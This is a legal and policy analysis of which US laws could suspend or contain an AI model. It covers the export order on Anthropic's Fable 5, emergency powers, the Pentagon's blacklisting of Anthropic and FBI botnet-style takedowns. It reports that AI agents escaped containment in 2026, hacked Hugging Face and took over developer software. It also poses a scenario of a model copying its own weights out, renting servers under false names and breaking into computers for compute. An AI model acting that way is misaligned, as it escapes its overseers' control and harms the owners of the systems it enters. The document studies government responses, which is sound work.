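Anthropic did not sue over the June order before Commerce withdrew it, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under ECRA and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later,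 so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. No ruling on the order's legality is publicly known.

The biggest legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use.

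Commerce could reply that access alone lets a foreign laboratory distill a model, by training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might be technology, and sending them to a user abroad would be an export. This theory works for particular dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily justify banning harmless ones such as recipes and homework help. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that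 Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which is the factual question the two sides disagreed on.

Lutnick's two legal grounds have problems of their own. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, but he required a license for every foreign person, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented but accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. The provision on emerging technologies is not limited to listed countries, but it covers only technologies "identified" through the interagency process with public comment. The government can point out that Congress expressly allowed interim controls by individual notice. A court would have to decide whether such a notice can come before the identification. If it cannot, Kessler's statement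 that there was no interagency review would count against the government.

A company may still find it difficult to win in court. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company would therefore have to show that BIS clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges tend to defer to the president's officials on national security. An order limited to the weights would be much easier to defend than the June order, but it would not have taken Fable 5 away from the public, because customers never receive the weights.

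The exclusion for published software is a weaker defense for Anthropic than it first appears. The rule mentions subscriptions open to anyone, and the public could subscribe to Fable 5. But subscribers received answers, not a copy of the model that they could pass on, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public.

A legal challenge could also rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts applied it to export controls in disputes about encryption that began in the 1990s. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the government could not make a mathematician get a license before publishing his encryption source code, though it later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies better to published research than to the weights of a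 commercial model, which people don't read. It might apply to the model's answers, which are mostly text that people do read.

If a court treated those answers as speech, the June order would be vulnerable. Judges generally expect a licensing system for speech to have clear standards and quick review, and Lutnick set no criteria or end date. Legion also argues that Fable 5 counts as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic restrictions. But that protection is in IEEPA, the emergency powers law, not ECRA, so it may not help against an export control order. The government would answer that it was regulating a hacking tool, not speech, and that an order about foreign access restricted Americans only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. No court has settled which description is right.

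Anthropic might have had a claim that no other developer could make, which is that the order was retaliation. Its relations with the administration had broken down earlier in the year over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company as unconstitutional, writing that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic could have asked a court to view the export order the same way. But retaliation would have been harder to prove in that case, because the warning behind the order came from Amazon, which had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success,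 and because Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks.

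## Could defense production or emergency economic law be used to stop a model?

Neither kind of law could probably be used to stop a model that an American company runs and Americans use. The president has wide powers over defense production and dealings with foreign countries, but Congress did not design either power for shutting down a domestic product. The export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026 have a similar gap, since they cover only foreign access.

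The easiest way to compare the laws is to apply each to the same order: "suspend this model for all users in the United States for 14 days." Users include the developer's own staff, because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face hacking had no customers. Fourteen days is realistic for an emergency order, since OpenAI needed ten days in July to shut down every version of that model.

### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

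As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Congress has recently extended the act only months at a time. In December 2025, it moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. It then extended the date to December 11 in a stopgap spending act, which the president signed on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

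The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to use the act against an AI model during that lapse would have had to wait for Congress. A pending bill would renew the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

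### What the president can order under Title I

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president two powers over private companies. He can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders (the priorities power), and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. Neither power requires a declared emergency or a foreign threat. Officials can easily show a link to defense because Congress has widened the definition of national defense several times. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that federal guidance says officials can use both powers to respond to cyberattacks.

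Agencies use the priorities power by rating contracts. A contract rated "DO" goes ahead of all unrated work, and one rated "DX" goes ahead of both DO-rated and unrated work. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes this rating system as probably the part of the act that affects government contractors most. Federal agencies used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made sooner.

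A suspension order doesn't fit this power because the government would not be buying anything. An official could try to get around this by having the Pentagon place a DX order for all the computing capacity the model runs on, leaving none for anyone else. The memo mentions proposals for the government to claim cloud computing in a crisis. But the government would have to pay for the capacity and have a real use for it. The developer might also move the model to another data center, and a judge could conclude that the purchase was a pretext.

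The allocation power comes closer, because Commerce's regulations let an official issue a "directive" that makes a company stop producing something or stop using certain services or facilities. Read alone, that could describe the 14-day order, but the same regulations reserve allocation for shortages, when priority ratings can't secure enough of something for national defense. The act also bars the president from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense. A model isn't scarce in this sense, because a developer can serve more users by adding computers.

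A government lawyer could reply that the computers themselves are scarce. The memo considers a version of this argument in which officials would allocate chips only to companies that meet safety requirements, or order other companies to put different work first, and calls it an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, so a court would have little experience with it.

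The penalties are weak for companies of this size. Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Representative Warren Davidson's June 2026 *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would raise the fine to $100,000, which is still very little for a leading AI developer. Executives would probably worry more about prison, and the government can also ask a court to enforce an order.

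Two sections of the Defense Production Act could help in an emergency, and neither expires. One protects a company from lawsuits for obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The other lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and shields those companies from antitrust claims. The memo suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause together, though a company could refuse to join. The attorney general has to approve an agreement first, so officials would need to prepare it before an emergency.

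In practice, presidents use the DPA to get more of something. Republicans in Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has been spending the money on energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. The act is also broad enough to justify some concern. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, recalls that former Senator Phil Gramm called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". But a president who used the act to shut something down would need a legal argument that no modern president has tested in court.

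### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is better suited to stopping an activity, because the powers it lists include blocking, preventing and prohibiting transactions. Presidents mostly use it to sanction foreign governments, companies and individuals. Anyone who willfully violates an order issued under it can go to prison for up to 20 years.

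To use IEEPA, a president has to take several steps.

1. He declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, names the emergency laws he will use, and informs Congress. He can do this in a day. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision.
2. He finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
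3. He or an agency issues an order about transactions or property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

Declaring the emergency is the easy part, and judges rarely question whether one exists. When the Institute for Law & AI counted, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, 65 of them based only or mainly on IEEPA.

The first serious obstacle to the 14-day order is the requirement that the threat come from abroad. If an American company's agent escapes from a data center in California because of a mistake in its training, the threat begins at home. The case for the order would be stronger if a foreign state had stolen the model, or if the agent had copied itself to servers abroad and was attacking from there. In 2015, President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and President Biden later relied on it in seeking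 to make cloud companies check the identities of foreign customers.

Even if the threat were foreign, the order would not cover every American user. When an American developer sells access to an American hospital, no foreigner is a party to the sale. The Treasury does interpret a foreign "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let it freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners were supposed to benefit from the money. The government could argue that foreign investors have a similar interest in an AI developer. But if that were enough, a president could freeze the assets of almost any large American company, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

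IEEPA also has an exception for information and "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the exchange of books, films and news with other countries. The memo says it is unclear whether the exception covers sending model weights abroad. A chatbot's answers look more like protected material, and Legion LegalTech makes that argument about Fable 5 in its case over the June order.

The closest precedent is President Trump's attempt in 2020 to ban TikTok under IEEPA because its owner was Chinese. A federal judge blocked the ban on new downloads hours before it was due to start, finding that it probably broke the rule on informational materials. The government thus failed to use IEEPA even against an app with a foreign owner, and succeeded only after Congress passed a separate statute in 2024 that made the owner sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court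 upheld that statute.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, another emergency law, lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as aids to navigation. The Institute for Law & AI says this could arguably include many of the computers in data centers. But it adds that no president has ever used the section, and a judge would have to accept that Congress meant its language about navigation to cover something like a server.

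### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA doesn't include the power to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world.

The ruling weakens the case for a suspension order less than it may appear to, because IEEPA lists prohibition among the actions a president can take but does not list tariffs. If a foreign company's model posed a foreign threat, a president could still forbid transactions with that company.

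But the decision makes it harder to extend IEEPA to an American company's domestic business. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before accepting that it gave the executive branch a power of great economic importance. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would surely raise this doctrine. The government could answer that two weeks is short and that a worldwide tariff affects far more of the economy.

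A 14-day suspension could also be over long before the courts reach a final judgment. Trump kept collecting the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against him. A trial judge can act much faster, as the TikTok case showed, but may hesitate if officials say that lives are at risk.

### Technology from foreign adversaries

The government would have a much better tool if the model were Chinese. In 2019 Trump used IEEPA to give the Commerce Department power over information technology from "foreign adversaries", a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. Commerce can prohibit Americans from buying, installing or using a product that poses an undue or unacceptable risk if a company under an adversary's control or jurisdiction designed or supplied it.

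In June 2024, Commerce used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program in the United States, saying Russia could use it for spying or sabotage. The ban covered every American customer, as the 14-day order would.

The Commerce Department's ban on Kaspersky software took effect much more slowly than an emergency order would need to. Kaspersky could keep sending updates to existing customers for about another hundred days. Under the usual procedure, Commerce first sends the companies involved an initial decision and gives them 30 days to respond. Officials could move faster if the president issued a separate order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

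A ban like this would work best against a Chinese chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, Americans may already have copies, and Commerce would have to find the people running them. Commerce could not use these rules against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for a model they built themselves, so the rules don't cover the companies whose agents are known to have escaped in 2026.

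### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The government also has powers over what it buys, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for autonomous killing in war or mass spying on Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, says that on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and that the company refused on February 26.

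Hegseth announced at the end of February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and made the formal decision on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. One statute covers the Pentagon's own purchasing, and Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Rita Lin in California. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that officials had acted out of a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

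The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out under FASCSA.

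The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress meant foreign spies and others with bad intentions. The majority decided that motive doesn't matter, using a dictionary definition of "manipulate" that covers any skillful control. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress was worried about deception, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

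The technology industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the court's majority has turned a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Frazier also argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress had different threats in mind. The Pentagon's supporters can reply that an army needs to know its software will work in battle, whatever the supplier's reasons for limiting it. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't require the government to call the old one a security risk.

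On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not publicly ruled on the request when he wrote on November 20.

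The supply chain risk designation does not stop a model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Everyone else could still use Claude, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public three months after Hegseth's decision. FASCSA also addresses what people might do to a product, so it fits a developer that limits its model better than a model that misbehaves by itself.

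The dispute may make a future loss of control harder to stop. Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's systems because it wanted to keep some limits on its model, so another developer that noticed something wrong with a model in military use might hesitate to restrict it. But the case also shows that the government can order a model removed from its own networks without waiting for a court, which would be useful if the model were dangerous.

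### Conditions in contracts and grants

The government could instead get a developer's agreement before an emergency. A clause in a federal contract could require the developer to stop offering a model for 14 days when an agency asks, so officials wouldn't have to find a statute that lets them suspend it. No AI developer is publicly known to have signed such a clause.

Many federal contracts already include a standard clause that lets the contracting officer order a company to stop work for up to 90 days. But the order covers only the work the government is paying for, so it would not affect the company's other customers.

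A president can order agencies to add new contract conditions under the Procurement Act, a law meant to make government purchasing economical and efficient. According to the institute's memo, AI safety conditions would probably survive in court, because judges have usually required only a reasonably close connection to that purpose. This may be too optimistic for a clause that would let an agency suspend a commercial product for everyone. Three federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden when he used the same law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and that requirement was closer to ordinary purchasing than such a clause would be.

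Grants are even harder to use, because the power to set conditions on them comes mainly from Congress. A company can also refuse the money. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms even though it had a $200 million contract, and the largest developers earn far more than that from other customers.

### Could a consumer protection agency do it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, even when the case has no link to defense or foreign countries. It is therefore the only federal office discussed here whose powers clearly cover an American company serving American customers. The FTC can't itself order a company to suspend a model, but it can ask a federal judge to do so. In urgent cases, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the company first. That order can last up to 14 days, the same length as the test order.

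The FTC would have to show the judge that it is likely to win. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A chatbot that emptied its users' bank accounts would meet this standard. A research model that breaks into another company's servers would fit it badly, because the model has no customers and the victim is a business. The FTC might have a simpler case if the developer had told the public that its models were securely contained when it knew they weren't.

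The Federal Trade Commission has made companies give up AI systems before. In several settlements, companies agreed to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security in its stores. But those cases followed long investigations and concerned privacy and false accusations of shoplifting.

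According to the memo, some commentators consider the FTC an "awkward tool" for national security threats, which its staff don't normally handle. The FTC's authority may still be the best choice among these laws when a product is harming many ordinary users. A judge would also examine the evidence at the start, which protects the company better than an order it can challenge only afterwards.

### Can the president act without a statute?

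A president who found all these laws too narrow might claim that the Constitution itself lets him suspend a dangerous model. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, he argued that his duties as president and commander in chief allowed it. The Supreme Court rejected his argument 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Courts now mostly use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's decision. If Congress has neither authorized nor rejected the action, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labor disputes and had decided against it.

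At the time of the steel case, the DPA included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers said the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A president today therefore has less authority over private property under the DPA than Truman had when he lost the case.

Congress has not voted on whether the president may suspend AI models, so his lawyers could argue that he is acting in the "zone of twilight." The developer would answer that Congress has written detailed laws on defense production, emergencies and exports, and left this power out of all of them. That argument would be strong in an ordinary product dispute, but judges might be more sympathetic to the president if an AI system were attacking the country.

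Truman also kept control of the mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. An unlawful 14-day order could last the full 14 days if the company obeyed it and the lower courts moved slowly. Winning in court after that would do the company little good, which is a reason for Congress to set the limits in advance.

### How the 2024 ranking has held up

In a memo, the Institute for Law & AI ranked existing laws by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing advanced AI. It put the DPA first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, funding conditions and FTC authority. The memo deliberately included laws that officials were unlikely to use, and it did not estimate litigation risk. It concluded that existing law could not support a complete system of oversight.

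The memo ranked the DPA first, but the law has turned out to be much less important than that ranking suggested. When the institute wrote the memo, Biden was using the DPA to collect information from developers, but Trump ended that in January 2025. No president is publicly known to have used Title I to restrict an AI model. The memo had considered such a use unlikely, and that judgment was more accurate than its ranking of the DPA.

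Export controls have overtaken the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a way to stop a model. The institute expected new uses of them soon, and in June 2026 they became the only federal law known to have been used to take a frontier model offline. One reason is that an official can impose them on a single company by letter, without a declared emergency or a shortage. The order's broad legal theory remains untested, so the case is stronger evidence that a company will comply with such an order than that a court would uphold it.

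The institute also correctly expected the government to use contract conditions. But in its memo, the institute had imagined officials demanding more caution from developers, whereas the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits. Emergency powers have had less effect than their third place suggests. The Biden administration proposed a rule on identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but no final version is publicly known. The FTC is not publicly known to have sued a developer over an escaped agent.

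The memo gave a low rank to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The president can block or undo a purchase on its advice. That could prevent a foreign buyer from owning a developer, but it would not shut down the developer's model.

### The laws compared

The table assumes that the developer is American unless it says otherwise.

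| Law | Trigger and required link | What officials can order, and who is bound | Speed | Court review | Would it support the 14-day order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priorities | Need for national defense; no foreign link | Companies must fill government orders first | Days | Company can argue that the order exceeds the act | No, except perhaps indirectly by buying up computing capacity |
| DPA allocation | Shortage that threatens national defense; no foreign link | Companies must use materials, services or facilities as directed | Possibly days; unused since the Cold War | Largely untested | Doubtful |
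| IEEPA with the National Emergencies Act | Declared emergency over a substantially foreign threat | Ban on transactions with a foreign interest; binds people and companies under US jurisdiction | Hours | Courts defer on the emergency but enforce the act's limits | No for purely domestic use; possible for a foreign company's model |
| Foreign-adversary technology rules | Undue or unacceptable risk from an adversary's technology | Ban on sale or use; binds suppliers and American users | Usually months | Company can sue; courts tend to defer on security | No; yes in principle for a Chinese hosted model, but slowly |
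| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Declared emergency or war; need for national security or defense | Closure or control of certain devices | Hours on paper | Untested | Very doubtful |
| Supply chain exclusion (FASCSA) | Risk that someone will manipulate a product the government uses | Removal from government systems and contractors' government work | Immediate in urgent cases; Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removal | D.C. Circuit; upheld 2–1, rehearing requested | No, only for government use |
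| Contract conditions | Company's agreement; link to government purchasing | Whatever the contract lawfully allows; binds the contractor | Hours if the clause already exists | Ordinary contract disputes, or a challenge to the condition | Only if the company had agreed to it |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practice; no defense or foreign link | A judge can order the company to stop | Days, if the evidence is ready | A judge decides before the order takes effect | Possible if consumers face serious harm |
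| Export controls | Risk from foreign access | License requirement for exports and releases to foreign persons | Hours | Limited; June order never tested | No, though a company may shut down for everyone if it can't separate its users |
| President's constitutional powers alone | Claimed necessity | Unclear | Hours | *Youngstown* is a strong precedent against him | Probably not |

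## What could the government do about an AI system its developer no longer controls?

Almost every power described so far works through an order to a company, and a company can obey only while it controls its model. If copies are running on machines the developer can't reach, officials have to deal with those machines and their owners. The FBI has developed useful methods for this by pursuing criminal and foreign hackers. These methods work best on a few known computers inside the United States and become less effective as copies multiply or move abroad.

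Suppose an American developer discovers that an unreleased model has copied its own weights out of the company. The copies are running on servers in Virginia, Oregon and the Netherlands, rented through accounts they opened under false names. They are breaking into other companies' computers to get more computing power. The developer calls the FBI immediately and shares everything it knows, but it doesn't control the accounts, and its shutdown system doesn't reach the copies. This case is fairly mild, because the developer is honest and officials know where to look.

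### Hours 0 to 6: asking the owners of the servers

The fastest step is for an FBI agent to call the companies that own the servers in Virginia and Oregon and ask them to suspend the accounts. This needs no statute, because cloud companies generally forbid hacking and false registration in their terms of service. Most would probably agree within hours, but the agent cannot order them to, and a cautious company may first want to check that it isn't cutting off a legitimate customer.

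Switching the servers off at once also erases some of the data in their memory and logs, which may show where other copies are. It may be better for the owner to disconnect a server from the network and leave it running. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials can, without going to a judge, require the company to preserve its records for 90 days. The company may also hand over a customer's files voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A model that is only stealing computing time might not meet that standard.

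### Hours 6 to 24: warrants

If an owner refuses, or if agents want to examine the servers themselves, the agents need a search and seizure warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. An agent swears to a statement showing probable cause to believe that the server holds evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. A magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, then rules on the request without hearing from the owner, and can do so by telephone.

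A magistrate judge can normally authorize searches only in the judge's own district, so agents searching computers in Virginia and Oregon would need a separate warrant in each state. They could manage that in a day, but the limit becomes a problem if nobody knows where a copy of the AI system is running, or if copies have broken into computers all over the country.

Since December 2016, Rule 41 has allowed a judge to let agents remotely access computers outside the judge's district in two cases. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016), a brief by a digital rights group, describes both. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. The second is when agents are investigating computer damage and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

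The second case would not cover the rented servers in Virginia and Oregon, because they are in only two districts and nobody has damaged them. If the copies have broken into enough other computers, it could cover those. Agents might therefore use ordinary warrants for the servers and a single nationwide warrant for the victims' computers.

The FBI has used nationwide warrants mainly against botnets, which are networks of computers that hackers have infected and control remotely. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted a Chinese hacking program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and a French security company, Sekoia.io, had discovered that they could send infected machines a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect anything else on the machines or collect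 their contents. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. The last expired on January 3, 2025.

The PlugX operation succeeded, but PlugX already contained a command to delete itself, and the FBI had months to work. Officials responding to an AI system outside its developer's control would not have that much time. A copied model might also have no delete command, although its developer might know of weaknesses that agents could use.

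Other operations come closer to the imaginary case in some respects. In 2024 the FBI disrupted a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices despite the hackers' attempts to stop it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. The same year, agents removed Russian military hackers' files from home routers and changed the routers' firewall settings to keep the hackers out. The Justice Department said the firewall changes were reversible, so a similar measure could cut off a copy without destroying anything. In 2026, investigators from the Pentagon inspector general's office seized virtual servers, which are rented shares of a physical machine, in an operation against four botnets that had infected over three million devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The copies in Virginia and Oregon would probably run on virtual servers too.

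### The objection to mass warrants

Many people would welcome the FBI removing a rogue AI from their computer, but Congress has never specifically authorized the government to delete malicious programs from private computers. In botnet takedowns, prosecutors rely instead on the ordinary power to seize things used in a crime, treating deletion as a kind of seizure. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, objects to this legal basis, though he accepts that the takedowns did good, apparently without bad consequences.

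Edgar, a former intelligence privacy official, uses as his main example an operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. Magistrate judges in Houston issued four almost identical warrants covering infected routers anywhere in the country. The owners were innocent, and prosecutors could wait up to 60 days to tell them. The judges had to decide whether there was probable cause, not whether the operation would work or what might happen if it went wrong. Edgar fears that a future government could use the same theory to delete any program that a prosecutor calls illegal. He would let judges get independent technical advice and require the government to report back on mistakes.

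That advice would be particularly valuable with AI models. If the model was never released, no copy should exist outside the company, and agents can identify one by comparing files. But if the rogue system is built on a model whose weights anyone can download, agents would have to distinguish its copies from those of thousands of lawful users. A magistrate judge who has to rule in the middle of the night is unlikely to spot a mistake in that analysis.

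### Which crime did anyone commit?

A warrant requires probable cause of a crime, which is hard to show if no person meant to commit one. The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. It forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, and intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code. Practically every computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

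These offenses depend on a person's intent, and the statute does not treat an AI agent as a person. The Hugging Face break-in therefore fits the statute poorly, and President Trump's June order on prosecuting AI-assisted hacking cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a company could still be liable. They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that advises companies on this risk. One part of the CFAA punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, asks the model to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the outside world. They add that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

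A prosecutor using this theory would still have to show that someone intended the access, because recklessness is enough only for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. They also cite a case in which a federal court let a claim against Porsche go ahead over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche, like Morris, had intended the access.

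The legal news site Above the Law compares OpenAI's test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is not automatically a crime, and notes that companies normally remove safeguards to find out how well a model can hack. The comparison is fair for a first test but less convincing for the tests OpenAI resumed on July 7, two days after it learned that agents had taken over some of its own software. A prosecutor could argue that by then the company knew its containment measures were flawed.

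The problem of intent may not matter much for warrants in the first 72 hours. Nobody can rule out that early that an employee or a foreign spy released the model, and probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial. But if investigators conclude by the following week that no person was behind the escape, prosecutors may struggle to obtain further warrants, and an operation can need several (the PlugX operation needed nine). Agents would then depend more on owners' consent, or on the rule that police may act without a warrant in an emergency that threatens life.

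The CFAA also lets victims sue for their losses. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, because a written risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness. The same records would help investigators work out how a model escaped.

### Protecting the government's own networks

While the FBI works on the servers, CISA has to keep the copies out of federal systems. It can issue binding operational directives, which set security requirements, and emergency directives, which respond to an immediate threat. In December 2020, CISA told agencies to disconnect SolarWinds network management software that Russian hackers had tampered with. In this case, it could tell agencies to block the three known servers, fix whatever flaws the copies are using, and suspend AI agents built on the same model.

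CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have their own procedures, and hospitals, state governments and cloud companies can ignore the directives. CISA can publish advice for these outside organizations and telephone the ones most at risk. It also has a limited power to subpoena internet providers for the identities of owners of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure, so that it can warn them, but it cannot order those owners to do anything.

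### Hours 24 to 48: the copy abroad

An American warrant has no force in the Netherlands, so the Justice Department would ask the Dutch authorities to act. A formal request under a legal assistance treaty can take months. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, including the United States and the Netherlands, staff contact points around the clock and can have data preserved quickly. But Dutch officials would decide whether to seize the server, and they would need grounds under Dutch law.

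Friendly governments often help. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced an operation against a botnet that had existed since 2003. American agents seized domains in the United States, while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains hosted in Europe. The infected computers passed commands directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Copies of an AI model could communicate the same way. The security company CrowdStrike carried out much of the technical work with the authorities. In an AI emergency, officials might also depend on private specialists, including the developer's competitors.

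Officials would also have to decide whether to wait for Dutch authorities before acting. If the FBI shuts down the copies in Virginia and Oregon on Monday night, the copy in the Netherlands may detect this and move, or rent new American servers by Tuesday morning. Waiting until everyone can act together would give all three copies more time to spread. Edgar describes a similar weakness in the Volt Typhoon operation, which cleaned only American routers although the botnet was worldwide. He warns that a botnet can form again from even a small remnant.

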